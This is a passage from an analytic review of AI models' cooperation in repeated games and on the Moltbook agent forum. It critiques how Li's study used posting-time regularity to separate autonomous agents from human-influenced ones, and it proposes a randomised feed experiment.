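If Opus had kept these response rates but faced as much defection as Haiku, it would have cooperated about 49 per cent of the time. The gap between the two models' cooperation rates after the opening round would then have been about 12 percentage points instead of 32. This adjustment may be too large, since opponents' moves depend partly on the model's own. GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate is harder to attribute to its opponents' defection, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time after they cooperated.

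Models may also assume different goals. Affonso's example prompt lists the points but doesn't say what to aim for, so one model might maximise its own points and another the pair's. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models the explicit goal of maximising their own points, and most defected in single-round games. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so on a large scale. If the models differed less once they all had the same goal, training would have affected the goal they assume more than their ability to pursue one.

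Behaviour in the last round also has several possible explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6 per cent of the time in round nine and 56.9 per cent in round ten. Affonso suggests that training may have led the model to value cooperation for its own sake. Copying the opponent's last move would produce much the same result, because some of the scripted programs cooperate to the end. Gemini 3 Pro's drop to zero in round ten could come from a remembered rule about last rounds.

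A more direct test would compare one model before and after a single stage of training. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues came close by including two versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to weaken its alignment training. These versions cooperated differently from the originals. This is some evidence that alignment training influences cooperation, although the modification may have affected other abilities.

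### Agents on a public platform

Laboratory games use artificial tasks and usually involve few agents. A public platform can have thousands of agents with real owners, and nobody designed it to test cooperation. But the agents may run on different models and follow different instructions, and an owner can tell an agent what to write.

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish the agents' own activity from human prompting by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw, the software that many agents used, wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. Li therefore took regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human intervention.

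Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li counted the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9 per cent were unclear.

A security breach then closed the site for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, which provided a natural experiment. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, because 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Elsewhere, however, Li says the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after it because autonomous agents returned first, without needing to be reconnected. These explanations contradict each other,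 so the shutdown does little to validate the method.

The shutdown could also distort the measure. An agent that posted exactly every four hours during the two-week study, except during the shutdown, would score about 1.02 if the calculation included the 44-hour gap. Li's method would then count it as human-influenced.

Other work casts doubt on the link between irregular timing and human control. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active persistent accounts and found irregular timing in 99 of them, although many acted too quickly and too often for a person. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation, but notes that an agent may break its schedule because another agent mentions it, a connection fails or its owner's laptop shuts down. Regular posting doesn't rule out human influence either, since an owner can write the instructions once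 and leave the agent to follow them.

Agents on Moltbook showed little sign of reciprocity. Li found that about 1 per cent of the links between commenters and the agents they replied to were mutual, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human social networks. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a success rate of 6.7 per cent in cooperative tasks and warns against treating it as evidence of a robust ability to cooperate. Instructions may also matter. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that, even in a study that found the agents' social life hollow, this changed when their instructions changed.

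METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a case of large-scale cooperation between agents in August 2026, but an investigation after the event can't isolate a cause the way a controlled experiment can.

A platform's operators could run such an experiment. On Moltbook, 85.9 per cent of first contacts came through new posts in the feed, so the low reciprocity may result from what the site shows its agents. The operators could give a randomly chosen half of the agents a feed that highlights posts by agents that have replied to them. If reciprocity rose only in that half, the feed's design would explain at least part of the low rate.
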